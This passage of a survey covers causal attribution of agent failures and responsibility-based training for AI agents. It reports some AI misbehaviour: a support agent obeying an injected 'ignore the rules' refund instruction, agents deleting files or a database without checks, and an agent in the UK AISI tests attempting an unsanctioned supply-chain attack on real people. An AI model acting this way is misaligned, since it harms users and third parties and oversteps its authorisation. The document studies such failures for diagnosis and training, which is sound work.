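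The method then selects the actions with the best guaranteed result across all the remaining models. In five simulated environments, these actions did better in the worst case than actions chosen with a Gumbel-max model. Some advantage is expected because only the first method plans for the worst case, so the size of the difference is more informative. In the sepsis simulator, the average worst-case score was 1,660, compared with −85 for the Gumbel-max model.

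In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the method to probabilities estimated from data and use it to look for faulty actions. They search for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have raised its expected reward to a chosen level under every compatible model, and describe the result as a "robust, policy-based analogue of actual causes". In one run, an agent crossing a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of those paths reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of paths reached it. Which actions were at fault therefore depends on whether the outcome to be explained is entering the fire or failing to reach the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so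 an investigator who relied on it could stop looking for faulty actions too soon.

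## Finding the wrong step in a language-model agent's run

Lally and colleagues could give only ranges because nobody can treat the same patient twice. A language-model agent's run is easier to repeat, because its developer can restore the exact text the model received at any step, change one thing and let the agent continue. It takes less work to give the log to a language model and ask which step was wrong, but the answer is only an opinion about what would have happened. A rerun provides evidence of that, as long as it matches the counterfactual used in the theories of causation.

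### Rerunning from a changed step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for such reruns. In its example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call to the refund tool did the damage, but it only carried out the decision made in the step before.

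To measure how much a step mattered, the software does the following:

1. It restores the state before that step, including the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the whole message history.
2. It lets the model choose its action again, without changing anything else. This is called resampling.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end and scores the result from 0 (fine) to 1 (bad).
4. It repeats this many times, averages the scores and subtracts the score of the actual run. The difference is the step's effect, and the software reports it with a confidence interval.

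The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the history or switch to another model. Resampling has the advantage that nobody has to decide what the agent should have done instead.

Suppose the file-deleting agent's run has three steps: it lists the files, decides whether to delete them without checking for a backup, and sends the command. There is no backup and no purge job. At the second step the model chooses deletion half the time, and the third step always carries out the decision. Resampling the third step leaves the loss certain, so its effect is 0. Resampling the second lowers the probability of loss from 1 to 0.5, an effect of −0.5. Resampling the first step also gives −0.5, even though listing the files did no harm, because the agent then decides again at the second step.

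Shah therefore selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is the second step, the last one at which a new decision could still have saved the files.

When two steps cause a failure only together, the software can instead hold different groups of steps at their actual values, resample the rest, and divide the effect with the Shapley value. Shah tested this on an artificial model in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The correct total effect was 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The two steps' estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received almost nothing. Resampling one step at a time and adding up the sizes of the effects would give 1.61, which is far too much. Resampling the first step also redraws the second, which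 gives 0.91, and resampling the second alone adds another 0.7.

In another artificial model, the point-of-commitment rule found the one decisive step out of three. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not that the method finds errors in real agents' runs. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools because rerunning a real refund or deletion would have real effects.

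### Errors that resampling misses

Resampling is a probabilistic but-for test, so it fails in cases of preemption. In the actual case of the file-deletion example, the owner loses the files in every rerun, whatever the agent does, so every step has an effect of 0. Detecting the deletion as a cause would require stopping the job from purging during the reruns, as the Halpern–Pearl definition does by holding P at 0.

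The method also misses a mistake that the model always makes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that if a model always chooses the same action at some step, resampling returns that action and the measured effect is exactly 0, however decisive the step was. The method would therefore find fault with an agent that deletes files without checking in half its runs, but not with one that does so in every run. Mahale recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action, because an effect of 0 at a step where the action never changed means that the effect wasn't measured. Forcing a different action would measure it, but somebody would have to choose that action.

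Mahale is mainly concerned with what happens after the changed step. The paper uses an artificial run of four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. The first and third steps are coin tosses that affect nothing. The second, a retrieval of information, is also a coin toss. The fourth, a tool call, copies the retrieval's result nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call results. In the actual run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

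| Resampled step | Effect if later steps get fresh noise | Effect if later steps keep their original noise |
|---|---|---|
| First (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh noise, the irrelevant first step has the same effect as the retrieval, so no threshold on effect size can separate them. Mahale proves this for every run of the model. Keeping the original noise solves the problem because irrelevant steps then score exactly 0.

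However, a step can score 0 and still affect the outcome. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's result. Changing the retrieval then moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions, and these changes cancel out. The retrieval scores 0 even though its average effect is 0.25 when the tool call is held fixed.

Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that selects the step with the largest effect under the original noise. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always selected the tool call, while the other rule selected the retrieval in 52. Mahale does not call either answer wrong. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other rule finds the step whose own result made the difference to the outcome. An investigator has to specify which of these they mean by "the step at fault".

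Keeping the original noise is also difficult with a real language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a large vocabulary with probabilities that depend on the text so far. If a changed step moves 18% of the probability to other tokens, the best way of linking the original and changed draws makes them agree 82% of the time. Reusing the same random number can produce much less agreement, because moving probability from one token to another shifts the ranges of random numbers assigned to all the tokens between them. In Mahale's calculations for artificial vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens, agreement ranged from 63% down to 0.4%.

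Even an unchanged rerun may not reproduce the original. Mahale cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 responses to one prompt included 80 different versions, although the randomness setting was zero. The responses differed because the load on the server varied, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Shah therefore reports how often a replay matches the original actions.

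### Language models as nondeterministic causal models

Keeping the noise makes sense only if there is a definite noise value behind each choice. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that it is better to model language models without one and to treat each token as a truly random draw from the probabilities the model computes. Computers generate their "random" numbers by fixed rules, often starting from something like the time of day. If we took those rules into account, the answer to "What would the model have written if the prompt had been different?" could depend on whether the model ran on Tuesday or Wednesday, which hardly anyone asking the question has in mind.

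Running a model on a different prompt is then enough to find out what it might have written in response. This follows from the rule that a variable keeps its actual value if its inputs are the same in the counterfactual world, and otherwise takes a value according to its ordinary probabilities. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so a different prompt changes the input to every later choice, and nothing carries over from the actual output.

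Two other groups, led by Ivi Chatzi and Shauli Ravfogel, instead hold the sampling noise fixed, using a Gumbel-max model. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely under either of two prompts, and it picks 1 under the first. With the noise held fixed, it would certainly have picked 1 under the second prompt too, whereas on Beckers's account every number would still have been equally likely.

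Beckers regards the preference for results close to the actual one as a bias. It helps researchers compare models with fewer samples, but hinders a search for small changes to a prompt that would have produced a very different answer. Anyone who wants the bias can add it by excluding some results, without fixing the noise. Beckers's method also doesn't need access to how a model draws its tokens, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can only query.

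The rule gives sensible results in Mahale's four-step example. The irrelevant first step has an effect of 0, because the retrieval does not depend on it and keeps its actual value when that step changes. The retrieval's effect is −0.475. In a run where the tool call reversed a retrieval of 1, the effect is −0.225 rather than the misleading zero.

The later steps of a real agent usually depend on the earlier ones, because the model's input at each step includes the whole history. Rewording an irrelevant remark at step 2 changes the input at step 3, so every later choice could change. Under Beckers's rule, fresh reruns are then the correct counterfactual, but they can still make irrelevant steps look as important as decisive ones. Choosing among the steps still requires a rule like Shah's.

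The result also covers only the language model. Beckers notes that it does not carry over to standard decision processes, which often leave out hidden factors and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent's run combines a language model with such a process. A reasonable rerun would resample the model's choices but keep the facts about the server fixed, such as whether a backup existed or the network was down.

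### Asking a model to read the log

Many methods avoid rerunning the agents. Their most common benchmark is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, 58 from a hand-designed system and 126 from automatically generated teams. Experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

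That last rule is a convention with no counterpart in the theories of actual causation. Suppose an agent skips the check for a backup at step 2 and deletes the files at step 5, and no scheduled purge job would have deleted them anyway. Correcting either step would have saved the files, so both pass the but-for test and both are actual causes, but only step 2 is a correct answer on the benchmark. If two mistakes would each have ruined the run alone, correcting just one doesn't save it, so no step qualifies as the benchmark's answer. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, each mistake is still a cause or part of one.

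Deciding what counts as a correction also requires judgement. If correcting a step meant replacing it with the ideal action, the first step would be decisive in every failed run of a question-answering task, because the agent could have stated the right answer there. Annotators therefore have to decide whether an action was a mistake before asking whether correcting it would have helped.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different convention for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. The run was recoverable until the checker failed, so the checker is at fault under this convention, while the agent that invented the fact is at fault under the earliest-step rule. Both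 errors are actual causes of the failure, so a method could analyse the causation perfectly and still give the wrong answer on one of the benchmarks.

### How accurate the methods are

In the best-known result from the 2025 paper, as Du and Chen (2026) report it in *Audita*, a language model identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would find the decisive one in 4.2% of the hand-designed system's logs and 19.1% of the others, or 14.4% of all logs, so the model did no better than chance.

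Methods that organise the log before judging it do better. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), divides a run into subtasks, has a model describe what success at each would look like, and works backwards from the failure. EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, traces which steps used information from which others and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It selects up to four candidates and asks a model whether repairing each would have rescued the run. AgenTracer and GraphTracer are small models trained specially for the task.

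The table shows how often each method found the decisive step in Who&When without access to the task's correct answer:

| Method | Language model | Hand-designed system | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| AgenTracer | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| GraphTracer | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.3% | 45.6% |
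| EMFA | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| EMFA | Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| EMFA | GLM-4.7 | 25.9% | 40.5% |
| EMFA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 40.5% |

EMFA with GPT-4o found the step in about 45% of all 184 logs, roughly three times the chance rate. Oddly, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat three much newer ones. EMFA includes rules for borderline cases, such as when to blame the author of a plan rather than the agent that carried it out, so some of its advantage may come from matching the annotators' conventions rather than from better causal reasoning. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the figures may understate what current models could do.

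The labels are uncertain. Experts judged what would have happened without rerunning the systems to check. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases nobody could reliably identify the fault from the log, because it contains what the agents wrote but not what they received. For TraceElephant, they recorded both in 220 failed runs by three systems. When their annotators first labeled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

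Accuracy depended heavily on the inputs. An agent that could search the full records found the decisive step in 30.3% of cases on average, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs and no description of the system. These tests also gave the agent the task's correct answer, and without it accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Among the models Chen and colleagues compared, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, and the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse.

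Letting the agent also test its guesses by rerunning the system raised its step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more of the 220 runs. This comparison may understate the value of reruns, because the labels came from people reading the records, and a rerun that contradicted them would have counted as an error.

Wang and colleagues report mixed results for FAMAS, a method that repeats each task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. With access to the correct answers, FAMAS found the faulty step in 41.4% of the hand-designed system's logs, compared with 29.3% for CHIEF. For the generated teams, it found the step in 23.8% of logs, compared with 52.0% for CHIEF. FAMAS also used six to eight times as much text per case.

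*Who Broke the System?* argues that replay verdicts can be unstable when several agents interact, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination. Its method, AgentLocate, has one model propose which step was wrong and several others review the proposal, then trains the first model on their feedback. Before training, neither the first model's proposals nor the reviewers' combined vote located failures well.

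### Several agents at fault, or none

Du and Chen object to the search for a single culprit and apply the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to agents' messages. To handle preemption, their system, Audita, first excludes any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then searches for sets of messages that, if changed, would have changed the outcome while other messages were held at their actual values, and grades them with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. It reports a cause only if a rerun confirms it. A separate check determines whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had written down beforehand.

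In one experiment, researchers inserted some faults into a system in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. The aggregator was supposed to combine the solvers' answers by a fixed rule. Of 145 failures, 138 were joint failures of a solver and the aggregator, so a label naming only the solver in those cases would have left out a cause.

The researchers measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones. Lower is better:

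| Method | Error in the mathematics runs | Average error in simulated robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Reruns that change one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

Audita's error is low partly because the correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that it uses. The other rows are more informative. Changing one step at a time was better than reading the log in the mathematics runs but worse in the robot accidents. Some of those accidents had two causes, each sufficient on its own. Removing either one left the outcome unchanged, so the single-step reruns assigned no blame, while reading the log identified one of the two.

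Another pair of accidents had identical logs. In one, a second command also reached the machinery, and in the other, a lock blocked that command. No method that uses only the log can judge both cases correctly.

Log reading failed most clearly in 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. The prompt allowed the answer "none", but the model blamed somebody in every run. A developer who uses such a model to diagnose a failure may therefore be given a culprit even when the cause was bad luck.

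Audita's computing time doubles with each additional candidate, and it can handle about eight in one second. It also requires repeatable runs. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be rerun, a reduced version found the decisive step 32.1% of the time. Ordinary prompts to the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, found it between 25.5% and 33.7% of the time.

### Judging one's own run

The log-reading benchmarks test how well a model judges another agent's run, but an agent has to judge its own run to learn from its mistakes. It might have an advantage because it can report why it chose an action, but that report may be wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a fluent confession that did not establish which action was at fault.

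Du and Chen's mathematics experiment is close to a test of self-judgement, because Qwen2.5-72B both ran the agents and judged the logs. Its error of 0.589 shows that a model can be poor at judging runs by copies of itself. But no other model judged the same runs, so the result does not show whether Qwen2.5-72B would have judged another model's runs any better.

Beckers suggests a more direct test of how well a model can predict its own answers. One asks the model how it would have answered a different prompt, then gives it that prompt and compares its answer with the prediction. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tried something similar in 2025, and Beckers reports that language models still did rather poorly. Their method is valid only when the model's output is not random, but Beckers's account extends it to random output by comparing the prediction with the results of many runs.

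The same test would work for an agent's explanation of a failure. If the agent claims it would have kept the files if it had checked for a backup, a developer can insert the result of that check into the history and rerun the next step 100 times. If the agent still deletes the files in 90 of the reruns, its explanation is mostly wrong.

### What a model believes and what it does

Even an accurate verdict is useful only if it influences what the agent does, and it can be hard to tell what an agent believed when it acted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on hacking exercises. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts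 at two exercises. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise with a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The technical report left uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, an agent's degree of blame for harming real people would be 0 if it was certain it was in a simulation, and high if it knew the people were real and expected to harm them. In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack.

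Asking the model would not settle what it believed. If it said, outside the exercise, that such an attack would be harmful, it would be responding to a different prompt, and its answer might not reveal what influenced its action during the exercise. If that answer counts as the model's belief, its degree of blame is high. If we infer its beliefs from its conduct instead, the attack could mean that it expected no harm or that it gave harm little weight, which are very different cases under the definition.

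## Training agents on judgements of responsibility

Training an agent requires a number for every action, even when nobody can establish what the agent believed. GRPO, the common method that trains on final results, gives every action in a run the same number. A judgement of responsibility could direct the penalty to the actions at fault, if it is accurate enough and practical to make for thousands of runs.

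### Earlier counterfactual methods

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster et al., 2018) uses counterfactuals to assign credit to individual agents in a team. The method holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the estimated value of an agent's action with the average for all the actions it could have taken, weighted by their probability. Suppose a team can expect a reward of 10 if an agent opens a door and 2 if it waits, and the agent is equally likely to do either. The average is 6, so the agent gets a credit of 4 for opening the door and a penalty of 4 for waiting.

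Thomas Mesnard and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their method, the baseline for an action can depend on later events, as long as those events reveal nothing about which action the agent chose. If a storm would delay a delivery whatever route the driver took, it lowers the baseline along with the reward, so the choice of route gets no penalty for the storm.

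Both methods compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour, using values that a neural network has learned to predict. But an action can be worse than usual without causing the failure, and the agent may have had no way of knowing it was worse. Three systems from autumn 2026 were designed to build some of these distinctions into training.

### Judging actions by what the agent could see

In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe ECHO, a training method for agents that use tools such as shop catalogues and payment systems. They call it "conceptually related" to Chockler and Halpern's theory, although it does not compute a degree of responsibility. In their main example, a customer asks for item A and will pay only by gift card.

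| Step | What the agent does | ECHO's label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B, which has the code K72 | New error | Penalty |
| 2 | Checks the stock of K72 | Inherited consequence | None |
| 3 | Keeps using K72 after the mismatch has come to light | Missed correction | Penalty |
| 4 | Goes back to item A | Successful correction | Limited credit |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | Separate penalty |

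A new error breaks a requirement that the agent could see. An inherited consequence carries an earlier error forward before any sign of it has appeared. A missed correction leaves an error in place although the agent could see it and had a permitted way to respond. A successful correction fixes an error, and the agent receives credit only if the record confirms the fix, not for claiming it. These penalties and credits are added to the usual signal from the final reward, which is the only signal for all other actions.

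The judge is another language model, Kimi-K2.6 Thinking, which does not change during training. It first reads the whole run and lists suspected errors. It then assesses up to eight actions in separate requests, usually six suspected errors and two other actions in case it missed something. Each request contains only the action, the tool descriptions and what the agent could see before acting. A bad result can therefore influence which actions the judge examines and how large the penalties are, but not whether it judges an action to be an error.

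Like the degree of blame, this rule takes into account what the agent believed before acting. If the agent had ordered K72 at step 2, before there was any sign of the mismatch, the order would have been an actual cause of the wrong delivery. But it would also have been an inherited consequence, so it would have brought no penalty.

However, the information an agent has read may differ both from what it believed and from what it should have found out. In the file-deletion example, the agent has read nothing showing that the backup is missing. The careless deletion would count as a new error only if the instructions or the tool's description required the agent to check first. Without such a rule, only the final reward could discourage the deletion.

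Because the judge's verdicts are used in place of a causal model, its mistakes directly affect training. To limit them, Diao and colleagues sort the verdicts into six categories, compare a sample from each with the assessments of two annotators, and exclude any category whose error rate might exceed 10%. A category with only 50 checked verdicts passes only if all 50 are correct. Individual wrong verdicts can still remain in the accepted categories, however, and the judge's error rate may change as the agent learns to behave differently.

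### Equal shares and limited credit for repairs

ECHO divides the damage from each broken requirement equally among the actions responsible for it. The purchase has two requirements, the right item and the right form of payment, each with a weight of 1/2. ECHO halves the weight of reversible damage, so the wrong item counts for 1/4, and steps 1 and 3 each get 1/8. If the credit card payment is irreversible, it keeps its full weight of 1/2, all of which goes to step 5. ECHO multiplies an action's share by 3/4 and adds a fixed 1/4 for a distinct error, even a harmless one. It then raises the result by up to half if the error spread, and scales the penalties down if their total is too high.

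Diao and colleagues adopt the equal division as a convention because the record of a failed run with two errors does not show whether either error alone would have caused the failure or both were needed.

ECHO's convention agrees with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility only if each error was enough to cause the failure alone. If all the errors were needed, each would have a degree of 1. In effect, ECHO treats every joint failure as overdetermined. Its shares match the Shapley value in both cases because the errors are interchangeable, but they would not if only one error could have ruined the run alone.

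An agent could earn credit for repairs by making mistakes and then fixing them. ECHO therefore limits the credit for repairing an agent's own error to half the penalty for making it. If the penalty for selecting the wrong item is 0.2, going back to the right one earns at most 0.1. The limit does not apply to faults that demonstrably came from outside, such as a service that broke down.

An error and its repair now always add up to a loss, but this does not guarantee that errors become rarer. The same neural network produces errors and repairs, so an update that makes repairs more likely can also make errors more likely. Diao and colleagues show that this happens in an example with one shared parameter if the tendency to repair is more than four times as sensitive to the parameter as the tendency to err.

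### What ECHO improved

Diao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 92 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, which tests whether an agent can help customers while following a company's rules. They compared ECHO with other training methods on six benchmarks. At both sizes, ECHO had the highest score on five benchmarks and was less than one point behind the leader on the sixth. But on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, one of the six, the larger ECHO model scored 42.1%, compared with 49.0% for a rival called Simia-RL.

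Comparisons that change only the training signal show more clearly what the judgements of responsibility contributed. On τ²-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.56% when trained with ECHO, 9.51 points higher than when trained with the final reward alone. A simple rule that penalized only the first error in each run scored 2.77 points below ECHO, achieving about 70% of the improvement. On BFCL-v3, a benchmark of function calls over several turns, ECHO beat the final reward alone by 8.76 points and the best simple rule, which penalized every error, by 4.42 points.

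Removing the decision-time judgements lowered the scores on both benchmarks more than removing any other component, probably because penalizing an action that looked right at the time teaches the agent to avoid a sensible decision. Removing the limit on repair credit lowered the scores least. The agent trained with Kimi-K2.6 Thinking as the judge scored 1.24 points higher than the one trained with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, although the Qwen model is better at using tools itself.

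### An agent that diagnoses its own runs

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, FAULT, that uses no separate judge during training. The same network performs a task and then diagnoses its own finished run, with the run's success or failure given as input. Unlike ECHO, FAULT has no rule against hindsight.

The agent first learns to write diagnoses from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger model reviewed 2,880 runs of ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and recorded the mistake, the step and an exact quote from that step for each error. Zhu and colleagues sorted the mistakes into a fixed list of types and trained the agent to report errors in the same form. During reinforcement learning, the agent writes three diagnoses of every run.

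A program discards any reported error whose quote does not appear word for word in the step the agent cited. The same check rejected 4.6% of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol reported. It catches invented evidence, but a genuine quote does not prove that the step was wrong or caused harm.

Before reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's diagnoses with its teacher's on 200 runs they had set aside. Of the broad kinds of error the agent reported, 81% matched the teacher's diagnosis, but the agent found only 56% of those the teacher had reported. It placed the main error within two steps of the correct step in 48% of cases, short of the researchers' target of 60%. Its ability to find the teacher's errors improved slightly during reinforcement learning.

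### Prices from regression

A list of errors does not show how much each one matters, so FAULT estimates a price for each type from the results of runs at the same task. Suppose one of two runs succeeded. For a single type of error, the model gives the probability that it was the first run as:

e^(βx₁) / (e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of such errors per step in the two runs, and β is the coefficient to estimate. If the first run has no such errors, the second has them in a fifth of its steps, and β = −5, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The regression fits one coefficient for each error type to best explain which runs succeeded, with some adjustments for small samples. During training, the type with the most negative coefficient gets a penalty of 1, other types with negative coefficients get proportionally smaller penalties, and types with positive coefficients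 get none.

Zhu and colleagues state that these prices reflect associations, not causal effects. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three levels of causal question. For a car, one can ask how often hard braking and accidents occur together, whether braking hard now would prevent an accident, or whether braking hard did prevent one. Whether an action caused a particular failure is a question of the third kind, but FAULT's prices concern the first.

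The most common error in the ALFWorld experiment shows how unstable such associations can be. In this error, which Zhu and colleagues call "search-state amnesia", the agent treats places it has already searched as unexplored. The first regression gave the error a slightly positive coefficient, so its weight was 0. The next regression, 30 updates into training, gave it the highest weight of all the errors. Lack of success may also cause the revisits, since an agent that cannot find an object keeps searching and has more chances to return to the same place.

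### The penalty budget

To set a run's total penalty, FAULT adds up the penalty values of the run's errors, divides by the number of steps and multiplies by a strength factor that falls to zero by the end of training. It then splits the total among the steps that the diagnoses cite, in proportion to the penalty values, with extra weight for the earliest. FAULT caps the total at 90% of the difference in reward between success and failure, so when it compares whole runs, a diagnosed error cannot make a step in a successful run count as worse than a step in a failed one.

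In one run, the agent had to find some lettuce, clean it and put it on a side table. It searched five places and then went back to the fridge, whose contents it had already seen. It never found the lettuce. FAULT assigned 82% of the penalty to that return to the fridge and 18% to a later return to an empty cabinet. All eight runs of this task failed, so GRPO's outcome signal would have been zero for every step.

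In another run, the method penalized a useful action. The agent had to heat a tomato and made three attempts that had no effect. It later examined the tomato, found that it was still cold, heated it properly and finished the task. The method assigned 89% of the penalty to the three failed attempts and 10% to the examination, even though the examination led the agent to correct its mistake.

### FAULT's results

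GRPO provides no training signal when all the runs in a group succeed or all fail, because every reward equals the average. Such groups made up 59–64% of training groups on ALFWorld. FAULT can still distinguish these runs by their errors. It found a usable difference in 95% of all groups, compared with 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO, which also compares actions from similar situations in different runs.

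These figures measure how often there was a signal, not how often it was correct. For FAULT, they use the scores before the strength factor reduces them. Based on the penalties actually applied, FAULT's coverage was 85% over all of training but only 20% in the last 20 updates.

FAULT also penalized 62% of successful runs. Like the degree of blame, it can penalize an agent for a careless action even if the outcome is good.

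To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, mark the decisive error in 300 failed runs from each of FAULT and GiGPO. They ranked the steps of each run by penalty and averaged 1/rank for the marked step, counting its immediate neighbours as matches too. A score of 1 would mean that the largest penalty always fell on or next to the marked step. FAULT scored 0.494 and GiGPO 0.303, compared with 0.266 for a random ranking. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 of its 300 runs, and GiGPO's in 21 of 300.

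The test compares one model's judgements with another's, and nobody reran the tasks with the marked steps corrected. Both models could make the same mistakes, which is a serious concern because language models do poorly on benchmarks of failed runs. A second round of marking on 48 runs agreed with the first to within one step only 75% of the time.

The table gives the task results, in percent, for the model with 4 billion parameters. In WebShop, the agent must buy a product that matches a request, and the average score includes partial matches. SEED is a competing method in which the agent learns from its own written analyses.

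| Method | ALFWorld tasks | WebShop average score | WebShop exact purchases | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 39.7 |
| GRPO, after learning to diagnose | 71.6 | 82.2 | 66.4 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO, after learning to diagnose | 80.6 | 83.5 | 68.0 | 46.5 |
| SEED | 84.3 | 86.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 | 43.8 |

FAULT had the best results on ALFWorld and the highest average score on WebShop. SEED did better on exact purchases, and three methods did better on questions that require a web-style search. The search tasks last at most four steps, so there is less to gain from locating an error.

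Learning to write diagnoses accounts for much of the improvement. Without any penalties for diagnosed errors, it raised GRPO's score on ALFWorld from 49.3% to 71.6%, just over half of the gap between GRPO and FAULT. Updating the penalties seems to have contributed little. A version that kept the initial penalties and had no limit on the budget solved 120 of the 134 test tasks, compared with 122 for the full method, even though the initial penalties did not cover the most common error. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

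### Penalizing avoidable risk

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train self-driving cars in a simulator to merge onto a busy road among human-driven vehicles. CARGO assigns responsibility for avoidable risk, whether or not there is a crash:

1. For each action open to a car, a neural network generates eight possible versions of the next five time steps, for that car and for the others.
2. A second network estimates the cost of each version from collisions and near misses. The risk of the action is the average of the two worst costs.
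3. The method builds a safe reference policy by shifting the car's current probabilities towards actions with lower risk.
4. The car's responsibility is the risk of its actual action minus the average risk under the reference policy, or 0 if the difference is negative.

CARGO calculates the last step separately for each affected vehicle, weights each result by how strongly the car influences that vehicle, and averages over the run. As with counterfactual harm, a benefit to one vehicle cannot cancel a danger to another.

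Suppose a car can keep its speed, with a risk of 3, or brake, with a risk of 1, and currently does each half the time. The reference policy multiplies each action's current probability by e^(−risk) and rescales the results so that they total 1. Under this policy, the car would brake 88% of the time, for an average risk of 1.24. The car's responsibility is 3 − 1.24 = 1.76 if it keeps its speed and 0 if it brakes.

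This resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, which compares an action with the best available alternative, but CARGO's reference policy depends on how the car currently behaves. If the car currently brakes 10% of the time, the reference policy brakes 45% of the time, and the car's responsibility for keeping its speed falls from 1.76 to 0.90. Comparing the two actions directly would give 2 in both cases.

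CARGO also differs from ECHO in what it assumes the agent could know. Each car observes at most four nearby vehicles, but the network that predicts risk uses the observations of all the self-driving cars. A car can therefore be judged responsible for a danger it could not perceive. This makes the judgement a poor measure of blame, though it may be acceptable when the aim is to make the whole group safer.

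Responsibility affects training only when a planned update would break the limits on expected safety costs. The method then searches for a nearby policy within those limits and requires cars with more responsibility to reduce their risk more, as far as a small update allows.

### CARGO's driving and attribution tests

Teng and colleagues tested the cars in light, medium and dense traffic, with three sets of 100 runs for each. A run succeeded if every car on the ramp merged and no car crashed. The table includes a version of CARGO that assigned the same responsibility to every car. The last column gives the best result from any rival method on each measure.

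| Traffic | Measure | CARGO | Same responsibility for every car | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Successful runs | 88.0% | 59.3% | 83.3% |
| Light | Runs with a crash | 2.0% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Medium | Successful runs | 50.7% | 49.7% | 48.3% |
| Medium | Runs with a crash | 2.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Dense | Successful runs | 31.0% | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| Dense | Runs with a crash | 4.7% | 6.7% | 10.7% |

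CARGO outperforms its rivals most clearly in dense traffic, but even there about 64% of runs ended with neither a crash nor a successful merge. Assigning the same responsibility to every car lowered the average speed in dense traffic from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second, while the difference in crashes was small compared with the variation between sets of runs. Much of the benefit of distinguishing between cars may therefore be that those posing little risk do not have to slow down.

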